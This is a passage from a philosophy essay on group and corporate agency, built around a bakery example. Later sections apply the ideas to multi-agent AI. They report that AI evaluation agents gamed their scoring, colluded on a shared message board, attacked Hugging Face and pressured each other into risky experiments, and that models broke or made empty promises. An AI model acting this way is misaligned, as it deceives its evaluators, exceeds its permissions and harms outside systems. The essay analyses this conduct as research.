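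But if Andrea alone speaks for the bakery, "the bakery intends to give up rye" may only mean that Andrea intends it to. Pettit accepts that a group with a dictator might really be one individual who has got other people to serve his or her purposes. This is why the fourth element matters. If a board decides by voting and has to revise votes that contradict each other, as the committee did, its conclusions may not match the views of any director. By contrast, a company with one all-powerful owner would be a legal person and a thriving business, but quite possibly not a further agent.

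### Staff who only want their wages

The driver intends to drive to the hospital because he is paid to, but he doesn't intend that the bakery fulfil its contract. If a composite agent could act only through members who shared its aims, this company could barely operate.

Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, argues that most large ventures have members like the driver. He imagines a man who pays two others $1,000 each to follow his instructions for painting his house. One scrapes off the old paint and the other puts on the new. Halfway through, the second man says he is quitting. The first replies that he doesn't care, since he will be paid anyway. If he had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have picked up the brush, told the owner, or tried to change his colleague's mind. Yet Shapiro thinks that if the colleague relents and finishes the job, the two will have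 intentionally painted the house together.

But if the owner paid them only for a finished house, even two people who hated him would intend that they finish it. So the problem arises when people are paid only for doing their own part, not whenever they work for money. Shapiro concludes that Bratman and Gilbert both require too much commitment. He adds that most employees of a large firm have never heard of each other, so their intentions can't depend on one another in the way Bratman's account requires.

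The painters do have a shared plan. For Shapiro, this means that someone designed the plan at least partly so that these people could carry out the activity, and that each of them accepts it. Accepting it involves doing one's own part and letting the others do theirs, but doesn't require knowing what their parts are. Authority can replace the bargaining that friends use to settle conflicts. Shapiro describes friends who sail from New York to Nova Scotia and appoint a captain, because on their last trip they couldn't coordinate in storms or agree on whether to stop in Maine. When two crew members' plans clash, the captain can resolve the conflict by giving an order. Anyone who has accepted the captain's authority and then ignores the order is acting against their own intention to follow orders, even if the captain is foolish or the voyage is criminal.

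Bratman could reply that the painters didn't act together but worked separately on the owner's house, which may be the more natural description. It doesn't matter much for the bakery who is right. In Shapiro's example, the owner intends that the house be painted. Likewise, while Andrea and Heinrich run the bakery, they are the ones who intend that the hospital get its bread. The example of the indifferent driver shows that an aim can guide people who don't share it, but not that the aim belongs to the company.

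Pettit's second element requires even less of the driver than a shared plan does. He must take part intentionally, but only in the sense that a mountaineer intentionally risks her health, knowing that she is doing so but not aiming to. He also needn't take part voluntarily. Someone who takes a job to avoid starvation can be as much a member of a group agent as its founder is. But someone unaware that their work contributed to what the group does would hardly count as a member. This seems to draw the line in about the right place, since it includes the driver in the bakery but excludes a farmer whose wheat ends up in its flour.

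### The founders leave

The hospital's contract is with the company. If Andrea had signed it in her own name, she would still owe the hospital bread even though she is in Portugal.

Pettit's account of commitment helps explain why a hospital would accept such a promise. If you *report* that you intend something and then don't do it, you can say either that you misread your own mind or that you changed it. If you *avow* the intention, you give up the first excuse, and if you *pledge* it, you give up both. An authorised voice can't misread the group's mind, because what it declares is what the group thinks, so its declarations are at least avowals. The group can also pledge an intention if it has enough to gain from other people's confidence, but it can't pledge a belief, since the evidence might change. Pettit uses "commitment" in the game theorist's sense of staking something on one's word.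 This differs from Gilbert's joint commitment, and a group can commit itself in Pettit's sense without its members being jointly committed in Gilbert's.

However, a company can be bound by a contract it doesn't intend to carry out. Suppose that in the sixth year the board decides to stop baking, pay the hospital compensation and open a car park. The company is still bound by the contract, but it no longer intends to deliver bread. So the signature from the second year can explain why the company is answerable in the eighth, but not why it is still delivering bread.

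The founders' agreement can't explain it either. If Andrea and Heinrich jointly committed themselves to opening a bakery, they fulfilled that commitment on the day it opened. If they committed themselves to running one, they cancelled the commitment when they agreed to leave. Newcomers don't take over the original commitment. The driver, for example, has agreed only to drive. The founders' agreement explains how the company came to exist and perhaps why it has its particular rules, but the company still makes bread in its eighth year because people follow those rules now.

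This makes the bakery very different from whatever Andrea and Heinrich formed at the sink. At the sink, they could remove the whole's intention by agreeing to leave the dishes, and the whole had no way to stop them. Now they can't cancel the hospital's bread even if they both want to, but the bakery can, by a decision of its board.

Surviving a change of members is not enough to make something an agent, since a bus queue can do it too. Lewis-Martin (2022), in *What kinds of groups are group agents?*, suggests that the activities that make up an agent must also keep that same agent going, so that it runs down if they stop. A bakery, unlike a queue, recruits a new driver when the old one leaves, and pays him with what it earns from the bread he delivers. The suggestion also has to separate an agent's parts from things it merely depends on, and Lewis-Martin notes that a business needs customers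 but isn't made of them.

Two of Lewis-Martin's examples are less convincing. One is that nothing fundamental changed at Apple when Steve Jobs died, because Jobs only filled a position there. Even if nothing did, his successors might have wanted much the same things as he did. The other is that strikes make sense only if a company's goals differ from its members'. But employees can also strike against the goals of other people, such as directors and shareholders.

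### Intentions without a mind

Bratman now accepts that institutions can have intentions, without giving up his view of small groups. In *Shared Intention, Organized Institutions*, he builds from people's shared plans to social rules, which people follow and criticise each other for breaking. Some of these rules give certain people the authority to settle particular questions by a set procedure. An institutional intention is the outcome of such a procedure. If the rules let a majority of the bakery's board approve contracts, and a majority approves a contract to supply the hospital, then the bakery intends to supply the hospital.

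Nobody needs to share that intention. One director may have voted for the contract to please a cousin at the hospital, and another may have voted against it. Bratman presents the theory as a middle position between the views of Ludwig, Pettit and Shapiro that allows people to want quite different things.

The company also doesn't need a mind in which everything connects with everything else. That would remove the main reason for denying that a group with few attitudes can intend anything, but it also means the company may act without a reason. The review essay *Ontological Holism Without Mental Holism* interprets Bratman's institutions as real wholes built from individualistic building blocks, and notes that they have only a limited range of mental states and can act for literally no reason. If each director votes for a different reason and the procedure records only the votes, the hospital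 may get no true answer when it asks why the bakery has dropped the seeded loaf.

Another critic argues in *Bratman on institutional agency* that such modest foundations can't explain what an institution believes, what evidence it has, or the reasons for which it acts. This matters for blame, because if a loaf with glass in it reaches a patient, people will want to know whether the bakery knew about the glass. It also matters for goals, because anything that pursues a goal flexibly has to keep track of its circumstances. A defender of Bratman can reply that the staff do this for the bakery, but it is then hard to say which of the staff's knowledge counts as the bakery's.

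### Is the company a fiction?

Kirk Ludwig thinks people can say everything they want to say about companies without supposing that companies have minds. In *Do corporations have minds of their own?* (2017), he explains talk about corporations through *status roles*. A status role is a position, such as treasurer, with a function that people collectively accept and that the holder performs partly by acting intentionally in that role. He also thinks groups act through representatives, or *proxies*. When Andrea signs as director, her signature counts as the company's because other people have accepted her in that role. In Ludwig's view, the members are all agents of what the institution does, and no additional agent does it.

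This handles changes of staff quite well. "The bakery has supplied the hospital for six years" can be about whoever held the relevant positions, as with the American president's veto. It is less natural to call the driver an agent of a contract that he has never read and that was signed before he was hired. An example from Stoutland is also awkward for Ludwig. A school board in Minneapolis appointed a company as superintendent of its schools. Stoutland reports that the board interviewed the company's president but made clear that the company, not the president, would manage the schools. The arrangement didn't last long. Ludwig could say that the board wanted whoever filled the company's positions, which may well be all it had in mind.

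Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, distinguishes three ways of dismissing group agents and rejects all of them.

The first objection is that talk of group agents is only a metaphor, like "the market is nervous". The robot with the bottles suggests an answer. If being an agent means pursuing goals flexibly in light of what one registers about the world, then a bakery can literally be an agent. Someone who thinks that agency also requires consciousness won't be satisfied, but would have to deny that the robot is an agent too.

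The second charge is that the agency is real but belongs to someone else, such as the owner or the directors. This seems correct for Andrea's bakery in its first year. It is harder to maintain when a company's board reaches a conclusion that most directors reject, because it isn't clear whose conclusion that would be.

The third charge is that we can explain the social world without group agents. List and Pettit reply that complicated groups are hard to predict member by member. Moen objects that they underestimate how much members of a group manoeuvre against each other. For instance, to get an easy target, a production manager may tell the board that the ovens can't make more than 900 loaves. Someone who takes 900 to be simply what the bakery believes it can make will be surprised when the manager wants a bonus and the bakery makes more. In *Groups as fictional agents* (2023), Moen again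 challenges List and Pettit's realism, this time by asking whether group agency is just a fiction.

The manoeuvring does happen, but it doesn't always favour explanations in terms of individuals. A company's procedures sometimes catch it, for example when an auditor counts the loaves. If they usually catch it, an outsider can ignore most of it when explaining what the company does. Whether the third charge succeeds therefore depends on the company.

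### Evidence that the bakery has a goal

A statement on the bakery's website that the hospital always comes first would be weak evidence of the bakery's aims. On Pettit's account, the authorised voice settles what the group aims at only if the members go along with it. If the hospital regularly gets yesterday's bread while the cafés get today's, the members aren't going along with it.

Better evidence comes from what happens when something changes. Suppose that a researcher could observe the bakery under three conditions:

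| What changes | If the goal is only the directors' own | If the goal is also the company's |
|---|---|---|
| The flour mill closes | The bakery finds another mill | The bakery finds another mill |
| New directors arrive who would rather make wedding cakes | Deliveries to the hospital decline | Deliveries continue |
| A director could profit from short deliveries | Deliveries fall short, and nobody steps in | Other people notice and stop it |

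The closed mill shows that something is pursuing a goal and that the bakery isn't just running on habit. It doesn't show whose goal, since determined directors would also look for flour. The other two changes are more informative because they separate what the directors want from what the company is supposed to do.

If the new directors keep supplying the hospital with bread, they must intend to do so, but the goal may still be the company's. That depends on which intention explains the other. In the first year, the bakery aimed to supply bread because Andrea wanted it to. In the eighth, the director aims to supply the hospital because that is what the bakery does, and she would organise deliveries to a prison instead if the board voted for that. If changing her wishes would barely affect what the bakery does, while changing the board's decision would change what she works towards, the goal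 is more the company's than hers. It would be further evidence if the staff worked towards a target that no director favoured.

The bakery might also be responding only to the penalties in its contract. This is a version of the common objection that corporations are controlled by outside forces. Kendy Hess answers in *The free will of corporations* (2014) that suitable corporations act from "actional springs" of their own, roughly the states that move an agent to act. A researcher could test this by comparing two bakeries with the same contract and competitors. If a flour shortage leads one to cut its hospital deliveries and the other to cut its cakes, the penalties alone don't explain the difference. The researcher would then have to examine the priorities each company has set and whether they stay the same when the managers change.

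None of this would convince Ludwig that the company has a mind. He can accept every result and say that whoever fills the positions follows rules that favour the hospital. But this is different from saying that the directors happen to want the hospital to have bread. If the goal belongs to the company, the hospital's catering manager can renew the contract without knowing who the directors are. But if she hears that a new production manager gets a bonus for every wedding cake and that nobody checks the bread orders any more, she should start contacting other bakeries.

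## AI systems made of several agents: testing for a common goal

Software is easier to experiment on than a company, because a researcher can change one part of a system, leave the rest alone and run it again. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a test for composite agents based on this kind of experiment. Roughly, a group counts as one agent if a simpler model of a single agent pursuing a single goal correctly predicts what the group does, even when someone interferes.

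The test doesn't depend on what the members have agreed or how they think of each other. Jørgensen and colleagues raise the practical worry that several simple AI systems might together form an agent with a goal that none of them has and nobody intended. Such an agent would be formed by accident, but the same test applies to agents that people form deliberately.

### How the test works

A *causal game* is a diagram of a situation in which agents make decisions, with arrows showing what influences what. In a diagram of the friends' Friday evening, arrows would run from Andrea's and Heinrich's choices of bar to how much they enjoy themselves. A second layer shows how each of these comes about, including the policy by which Andrea chooses. An experimenter can change something in this second layer, for example by making the wine bar unbearably loud, and see whose policies change in response.

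Andrea's policy is a *best response* if no other policy would give her a higher expected payoff, given everything else in the game. Let *c* describe everything in the second layer except the decision-maker's own policy, and let *U* be some way of scoring outcomes. Leaving aside other standards of rationality, which the full definition allows, a decision-maker is an agent with goal *U* if:

for every *c*, its policy maximises the expected value of *U*, given *c*.

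The words "for every *c*" make this demanding. A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room is cold. If someone rewired the boiler so that it cooled the room, the best response would be the reverse, but the thermostat would still switch the boiler on when the room was cold. So it isn't an agent with the goal of a warm room.

However, the thermostat is an agent with a different goal. If *U* gives every outcome the same score, every policy is a best response, so anything counts as an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore also define a *non-trivial* agent, which must have different policies in at least two contexts. The thermostat doesn't meet this condition because its policy never changes.

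To apply the definition to groups, they use *causal abstraction*, a way of checking a simple model against a detailed one. The detailed model might contain every member of a group, and the simple one just a single agent. A sort of dictionary translates what the members do into what the single agent does, and changes to the detailed model into changes to the simple one. The simple model is a correct abstraction if two procedures always give the same answer:

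1. Make a change in the detailed model, see what happens, and translate the result.
2. Translate the change, make it in the simple model, and see what happens there.

Suppose two neighbours each walk their own dog at six. A model that treats them as one agent that wants both dogs walked predicts what happens every normal evening. But if one neighbour breaks a leg, an agent with that goal would send the other out with both dogs. If the other neighbour takes only her own dog, the one-agent model is wrong.

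### A goal that neither part has

Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a common design for programs that learn by trial and error. An *actor* chooses what to do, and a *critic* predicts how much reward each choice will bring. Neither has the goal of getting actual reward. The actor's goal is to get the highest *predicted* reward, and the critic's goal is to make its predictions as accurate as possible, which it achieves just as well by correctly predicting a failure as by correctly predicting a success.

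Imagine a dishwashing robot built this way, whose reward is its owner's approval. The owner approves 80% of clean loads and, being a little careless, 10% of dirty ones. The robot can choose a hot or a cold wash:

| | Hot wash | Cold wash |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the plates come out clean | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of approval, as an accurate critic predicts it | 73% | 24% |

The actor chooses the hot wash. Suppose the owner then buys a detergent that works only in cold water, so that the two washes' chances of producing clean plates swap. An accurate critic's predictions also swap, and the actor changes to the cold wash. A model with a single agent that wants approval correctly predicts the actor's choice both times. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds whatever the chances are, as long as the actor and critic both respond in the best way to their own goals.

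This solves a puzzle about incentives. On a standard analysis of such diagrams, neither the actor nor the critic has any incentive to affect whether the plates are clean, yet the robot as a whole tends to get them clean. Earlier researchers had proposed the one-agent model to explain this, but hadn't justified using it.

The robot is a better example of a composite with its own goal than Andrea and Heinrich at the sink. Its goal isn't inherited from goals that the actor and critic hold, and it needs no joint commitment. However, the simple model leaves out the critic, since the single agent's choice corresponds to the actor's choice alone. A sceptic could say that there is no third agent, only an actor that pursues approval because it has a good adviser. The simple model also can't predict what happens if someone tampers with the critic. If the critic's predictions were frozen, the actor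 would keep choosing the hot wash however many dirty plates came out.

### Sharing a goal is not enough

Two agents can have the same goal and still fail the test. Jørgensen and colleagues describe a version of the friends' problem with the wine bar and the pub, in which both agents get 2 for agreeing on the better option and 1 for agreeing on the worse one. If each agent makes its best response to the other, they may both get 2 or get stuck with 1. A single agent choosing for both would always take the 2, so the one-agent model makes the wrong prediction.

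If each agent instead assumes that the other will adapt to its choice, both go for the 2, and the one-agent model works. Team reasoning would lead them to the same choice. So whether the pair counts as one agent depends partly on how its members reason, even when they want exactly the same thing.

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a limit on when agents can appear at a higher level. A whole can't be a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

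- Each part involved in its decisions has a fixed policy, whatever changes elsewhere.
- The simple model keeps every distinction between the situations that the parts respond to.

The reason is that the whole can't change its policy if none of its parts ever change theirs. The second condition is needed because a model that lumps different situations together can make a fixed policy look flexible. If "cold" covers both chilly and freezing rooms, a thermostat that reacts only to freezing ones will seem to change its policy towards "cold" rooms when the weather gets colder.

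A thousand ordinary thermostats can't form an agent that wants an office block to be comfortable, because they don't change their policies when circumstances change. This requirement excludes few groups of people, since people do change theirs. It also doesn't help decide which groups of flexible members are agents, and Jørgensen and colleagues say that a fuller theory is still needed.

### Countries that vote on pollution

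Real groups will rarely fit a one-agent model exactly, so Jørgensen and colleagues also measure how closely a group fits. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's payoff is

*aq* − *bq*² − *dQ*²,

where *q* is their own country's pollution, *Q* is the total for all five countries, and *a*, *b* and *d* vary from citizen to citizen. So people benefit from some pollution at home, with diminishing returns, and suffer from the total.

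The researchers then lowered *a* by different amounts for different citizens, as a tax or a campaign might. They wanted to know whether each country would respond like a single agent with a payoff of the same form. A neural network learned from 1,000 such changes how to translate new preferences among the citizens into a new preference for the country. The researchers tested it on another 500 changes, with three ways of voting:

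- **Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG):** citizens report their preferences, payments make it worthwhile to be honest, and the country chooses the level with the highest total payoff for its citizens.
- **Median:** the country adopts the middle vote.
- **Random dictator:** one citizen, drawn by lot, decides.

The table gives the average error in predicted pollution, added up over the five countries. The baseline forecast is always the original level of pollution, regardless of the changes.

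| | VCG | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Error of one-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| One-agent model's error compared with the baseline's | 95.0% smaller | 88.6% smaller | 9.3% larger |

The VCG result was guaranteed, because adding up payoffs of this form gives another payoff of the same form. The country is therefore exactly a single agent, and the remaining error comes from the network's imperfect learning. The median result is more interesting because it wasn't guaranteed. Still, these citizens vote on a single number, which makes it easy for a country to be consistent. A country voting on several connected questions could run into the discursive dilemma, like the footbridge committee.

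A country with a random dictator still has a goal on the day it decides, because whoever wins the draw pursues a definite one, but tomorrow's winner may want something else. Part of the large error is also due to chance, since no model could predict who will win.

### What the test leaves out

The condition for non-trivial agents only partly solves the problem of constant goals, which score every outcome the same. It excludes things whose policy never changes, but something whose policy changed arbitrarily would still meet it, because any policy is a best response to a constant goal. So the test is informative only when the proposed goal rules out some behaviour. Supplying the hospital is such a goal for the bakery, unlike wanting whatever happens.

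Jørgensen and colleagues also place no general restrictions on how the dictionary translates changes from one model to the other, and think that any restrictions should depend on the case. Someone determined to find an agent could therefore keep adjusting the dictionary until the one-agent model fits. Testing the fit on new changes, as in the voting experiment, is a good safeguard against this.

A more basic limit is that the test detects goals but not intentions. An agent can pass by working out the best response afresh at every moment, without settling anything in advance. The test also doesn't detect commitment, authority or how the members understand themselves. Suppose one pair of people carries a table upstairs because they agreed to, and another pair does so because someone is paying each of them. If both pairs would react in the same way to every change, they get the same result,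 although only the first pair made any promises to each other. Jørgensen and colleagues don't claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency. Their test is for people who want to know what a group will do, and it doesn't show who would be entitled to complain if the group doesn't do it.

### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with many AI agents, programs built on language models that carry out long tasks by themselves. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that roughly 1,200 of them came to share a message board, where they posted over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI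 models.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they had a common interest in finding a general way to get a passing score. They soon developed conventions. An agent could claim to be the "owner" of a shared resource, or post HOLD, STOP or VETO to prevent others from doing something. One agent set up a personal mailbox that nobody used. About five hours later, another agent apparently had the same idea independently, and this time others copied it. After an agent accidentally posted in another's name, some agents began to sign important messages so that others could check who had sent them.

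Sometimes the conventions worked well. In one case, a shared file needed replacing, but its owner had stopped responding. A teammate looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, left time for a veto and then replaced the file. The owner later returned, thanked the teammate and held off making changes. In another case, an agent gave the others about forty seconds to veto a risky plan, heard nothing and went ahead.

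The agents also divided up the work. The one that started the main board handed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and more resources. While it was active, the newcomer sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board, and other agents passed many of these on. But different agents coordinated most of the attack.

Some experiments were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them but give the others useful information. Recruiters looked for agents that had little left to lose. One recruit wrote in its reasoning, "We should obey collective", and promised to take part, but then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent asked it to "please honor commit", adding that the result would help hundreds of others. The recruit's reasoning ends with a decision to go through with it, though METR couldn't confirm that it did.

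This is much like Rom telling Queenie to hurry up on the way to the shops. But what most agents did can be explained without a collective interest. METR used AI to classify why 100 agents joined the attack in its busiest hour, and each agent could have several reasons. Of the 100, 97 wanted information about how OpenAI was scoring the tasks, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the collective. METR didn't have time to check these classifications in detail.

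The agents were also very similar. Most of the activity came from a single unreleased model and roughly 5% from a second, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators. Copies of one model given similar problems may well do similar things, just as people in a park all run for the same shelter when it rains.

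### Would the board pass the causal test?

METR didn't run the causal test, but its findings give some idea of how the board might do on it. The simple model would treat the board as a single agent that wants a general way to get passing scores. Such an agent would use its least valuable resources for its riskiest experiments, which is what the recruiters tried to do. It would also move quickly to a better opportunity, and hundreds of agents left other projects for the attack within hours of it starting to look promising.

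A model with many separate agents explains the second fact equally well, since nearly all the agents wanted the same information. It explains the recruits' behavior less well, although some of them believed their own tasks were already lost. But the agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its own attempt minutes before the end, because it thought the benefit to others was too small to justify the risk to its own task. An agent that wanted only what was best for the group might have reached the same conclusion, but it wouldn't have given its own task any special weight.

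Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including the attack's main coordinators, and activity fell sharply. This is weak evidence of a common goal, because losing so many members would reduce any group's output. A more useful test would be to rerun the evaluation without access to outside systems and give half of the agents easy tasks that they could finish alone. If those agents still took on burdensome work for the board, each agent's interest in passing its own task would no longer explain it.

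### "Less than corporate agency"

*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) examines whether the agents' message board became something more than its users. The paper distinguishes the message board, which only stores messages, from "the Board", the social order that the agents created by using it. Nobody designed the Board. It outlasted individual agents, had different roles, and affected what agents did by giving them reasons to act. The agents created its conventions, but each newcomer encountered them as existing rules.

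Grinbaum concludes that these features amount to "less than corporate agency and more than statistical aggregation". The Board had no stable membership, no single procedure for making decisions, and no way for anyone to hold it responsible as a whole. Of Pettit's five elements, it most obviously lacked an authorised voice. Some coordinators were influential, but none could settle the Board's aims.

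This seems right, although "more than statistical aggregation" is a weak requirement. Grinbaum compares the Board's independence from its members with that of queues and markets. A bus queue gives newcomers a reason to stand at the back, and others will object if they don't, but nobody thinks the queue has intentions of its own.

Another definition of agency requires more than a queue has. In *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Fourie (2026) reports that List defines an intentional agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. The Board may have had something like a representation of how things are. Its agents worked for days in the belief that a scorer would check how they had reached their answers, though OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. But each agent held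 this belief itself, so it isn't clear that the Board held it too.

The paper's title comes from an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels plan to descend to earth and take human wives. Their leader fears the others will back out and leave him to be punished alone, so they all swear an oath on Mount Hermon to go through with it. METR's records show no similar founding moment in the Board's history at which many became one, and the first message on the main board was a request for help. Grinbaum thinks people are still tempted to tell the Board's history that way.

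The oath is very close to a joint commitment in Gilbert's sense. Each angel openly expresses readiness, they all know this, and none can back out alone. The AI agents swore no oath, but that alone doesn't rule out a joint commitment, because on Gilbert's view an exchange of glances can be enough. The parties must still express their readiness openly, though, and all of them must know that they have. Agents arrived over several days, and many presumably never read each other's messages. Gilbert's conditions could at most have held for particular pairs and small teams, such as the recruit and the agents it had made its promise to.

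The Board wasn't a full agent on either the commitment account or Grinbaum's view, though for different reasons. It could still count as one under the causal test, because that test requires neither an oath nor a decision procedure.

### What AI agents would need in order to commit themselves

The argument about Andrea and Heinrich began with the claim that each party can commit its own future actions. People can usually take this for granted, but an AI agent may not be running when the time comes to act. A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" may do nothing until the user writes again. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this an empty commitment in *Empty Commitments*. They gave AI models 293 requests for later help, such as reminders and callbacks. When the models had no tools and no information about their own limits, four smaller models made unsupported promises or claims in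 45.9% of their replies. A more advanced model did so in 4.4%, mostly because it declined or asked questions instead.

Some models promised a reminder that they could have set but never did. Others promised that a colleague would call back, although they had no way to ask one. Tang and colleagues note that one agent can't directly commit another, which is also why Andrea can't by herself commit Heinrich to doing the dishes.

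An agent must also keep track of who can cancel a commitment. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six models as assistants in a team's group chat. The assistant promises one person, say Alice, to book a room once the agenda is final, and then somebody tells the assistant to cancel. Only Alice, or someone authorised by her or the assistant's operator, can release the assistant from its promise.

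Without a stated rule, two of the larger models dropped the promise in 89% and 83% of runs when an ordinary colleague told them to. They also dropped it in 31% and 17% of runs when nobody had cancelled anything, so forgetfulness explains part of this. A smaller model made the opposite mistake, going ahead in 69% of runs after Alice herself had cancelled. Both mistakes would be serious in a joint commitment. An agent that gives up the plan whenever anyone objects isn't really bound by it, but an agent should also stop once everybody has called the plan off.

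These problems look fixable. One model gave fully correct responses 49% of the time when given a paragraph stating who could cancel promises, and 83% of the time when it also had a running record of its own commitments. The record serves the same purpose as Andrea and Heinrich's memory. But Wei and colleagues studied promises to one person, and handling those correctly doesn't guarantee that several agents can bind themselves together.

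Designers would also have to represent a joint commitment as something different from several separate ones. *A Dynamic Deontic Simplicial Logic for Joint Commitments* (2026) does this with a formal logic of obligation. If *a*, *b* and *c* jointly decide to go to a party, the logic assigns one commitment to the three of them:

D<sub>{*a*,*b*,*c*}</sub>(*a* goes and *b* goes and *c* goes).

If *b* then secretly decides to stay at home, she violates this commitment. In the updated model, *a* and *c* are still jointly committed to going, while *b* has a separate commitment to staying away. Gilbert would object that *b* can't release herself from the original commitment so easily. Anyone building such agents would have to decide whether one agent can leave a joint commitment this way.

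Authority is harder to give a group than memory or logic, because members can't give it more authority than they have. OpenAI had given each agent in the evaluation a task, but no permission to sacrifice that task for the others. The agents could therefore pool their power to act, but they had no authority over their own work to give to a group. On Gilbert's view, they might still have owed it to each other to do their parts, as two burglars working together do, but this wouldn't have reduced what they owed OpenAI.

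### Goals without commitments

None of this is necessary for a common goal. The actor and critic in the dishwashing robot make no promises to each other and couldn't understand one. Their designer arranged two simpler goals so that the pair would pursue a third, so the designer, not the members, formed this composite deliberately.

A common goal might also arise without a designer. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AI agents could form group agents by design, as in a fully automated corporation, but group agents could also emerge from a market in AI services. The paper suggests that specialised agents work more efficiently and have to coordinate, and that group agency could easily develop from this. That last step needs more support, because millers, bakers and drivers also specialise and coordinate, yet the bread trade as a whole doesn't seem to be trying to do anything. A market would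 pass the causal test only if its members adjusted to changes as one agent with a definite goal would, and specialisation alone doesn't ensure that.

If such a goal arose without any commitment, the members would have no obligation to each other to pursue it. When the robot's critic starts making bad predictions and the plates come out dirty, the owner can complain to the manufacturer, but the actor has no grounds for complaint against the critic.
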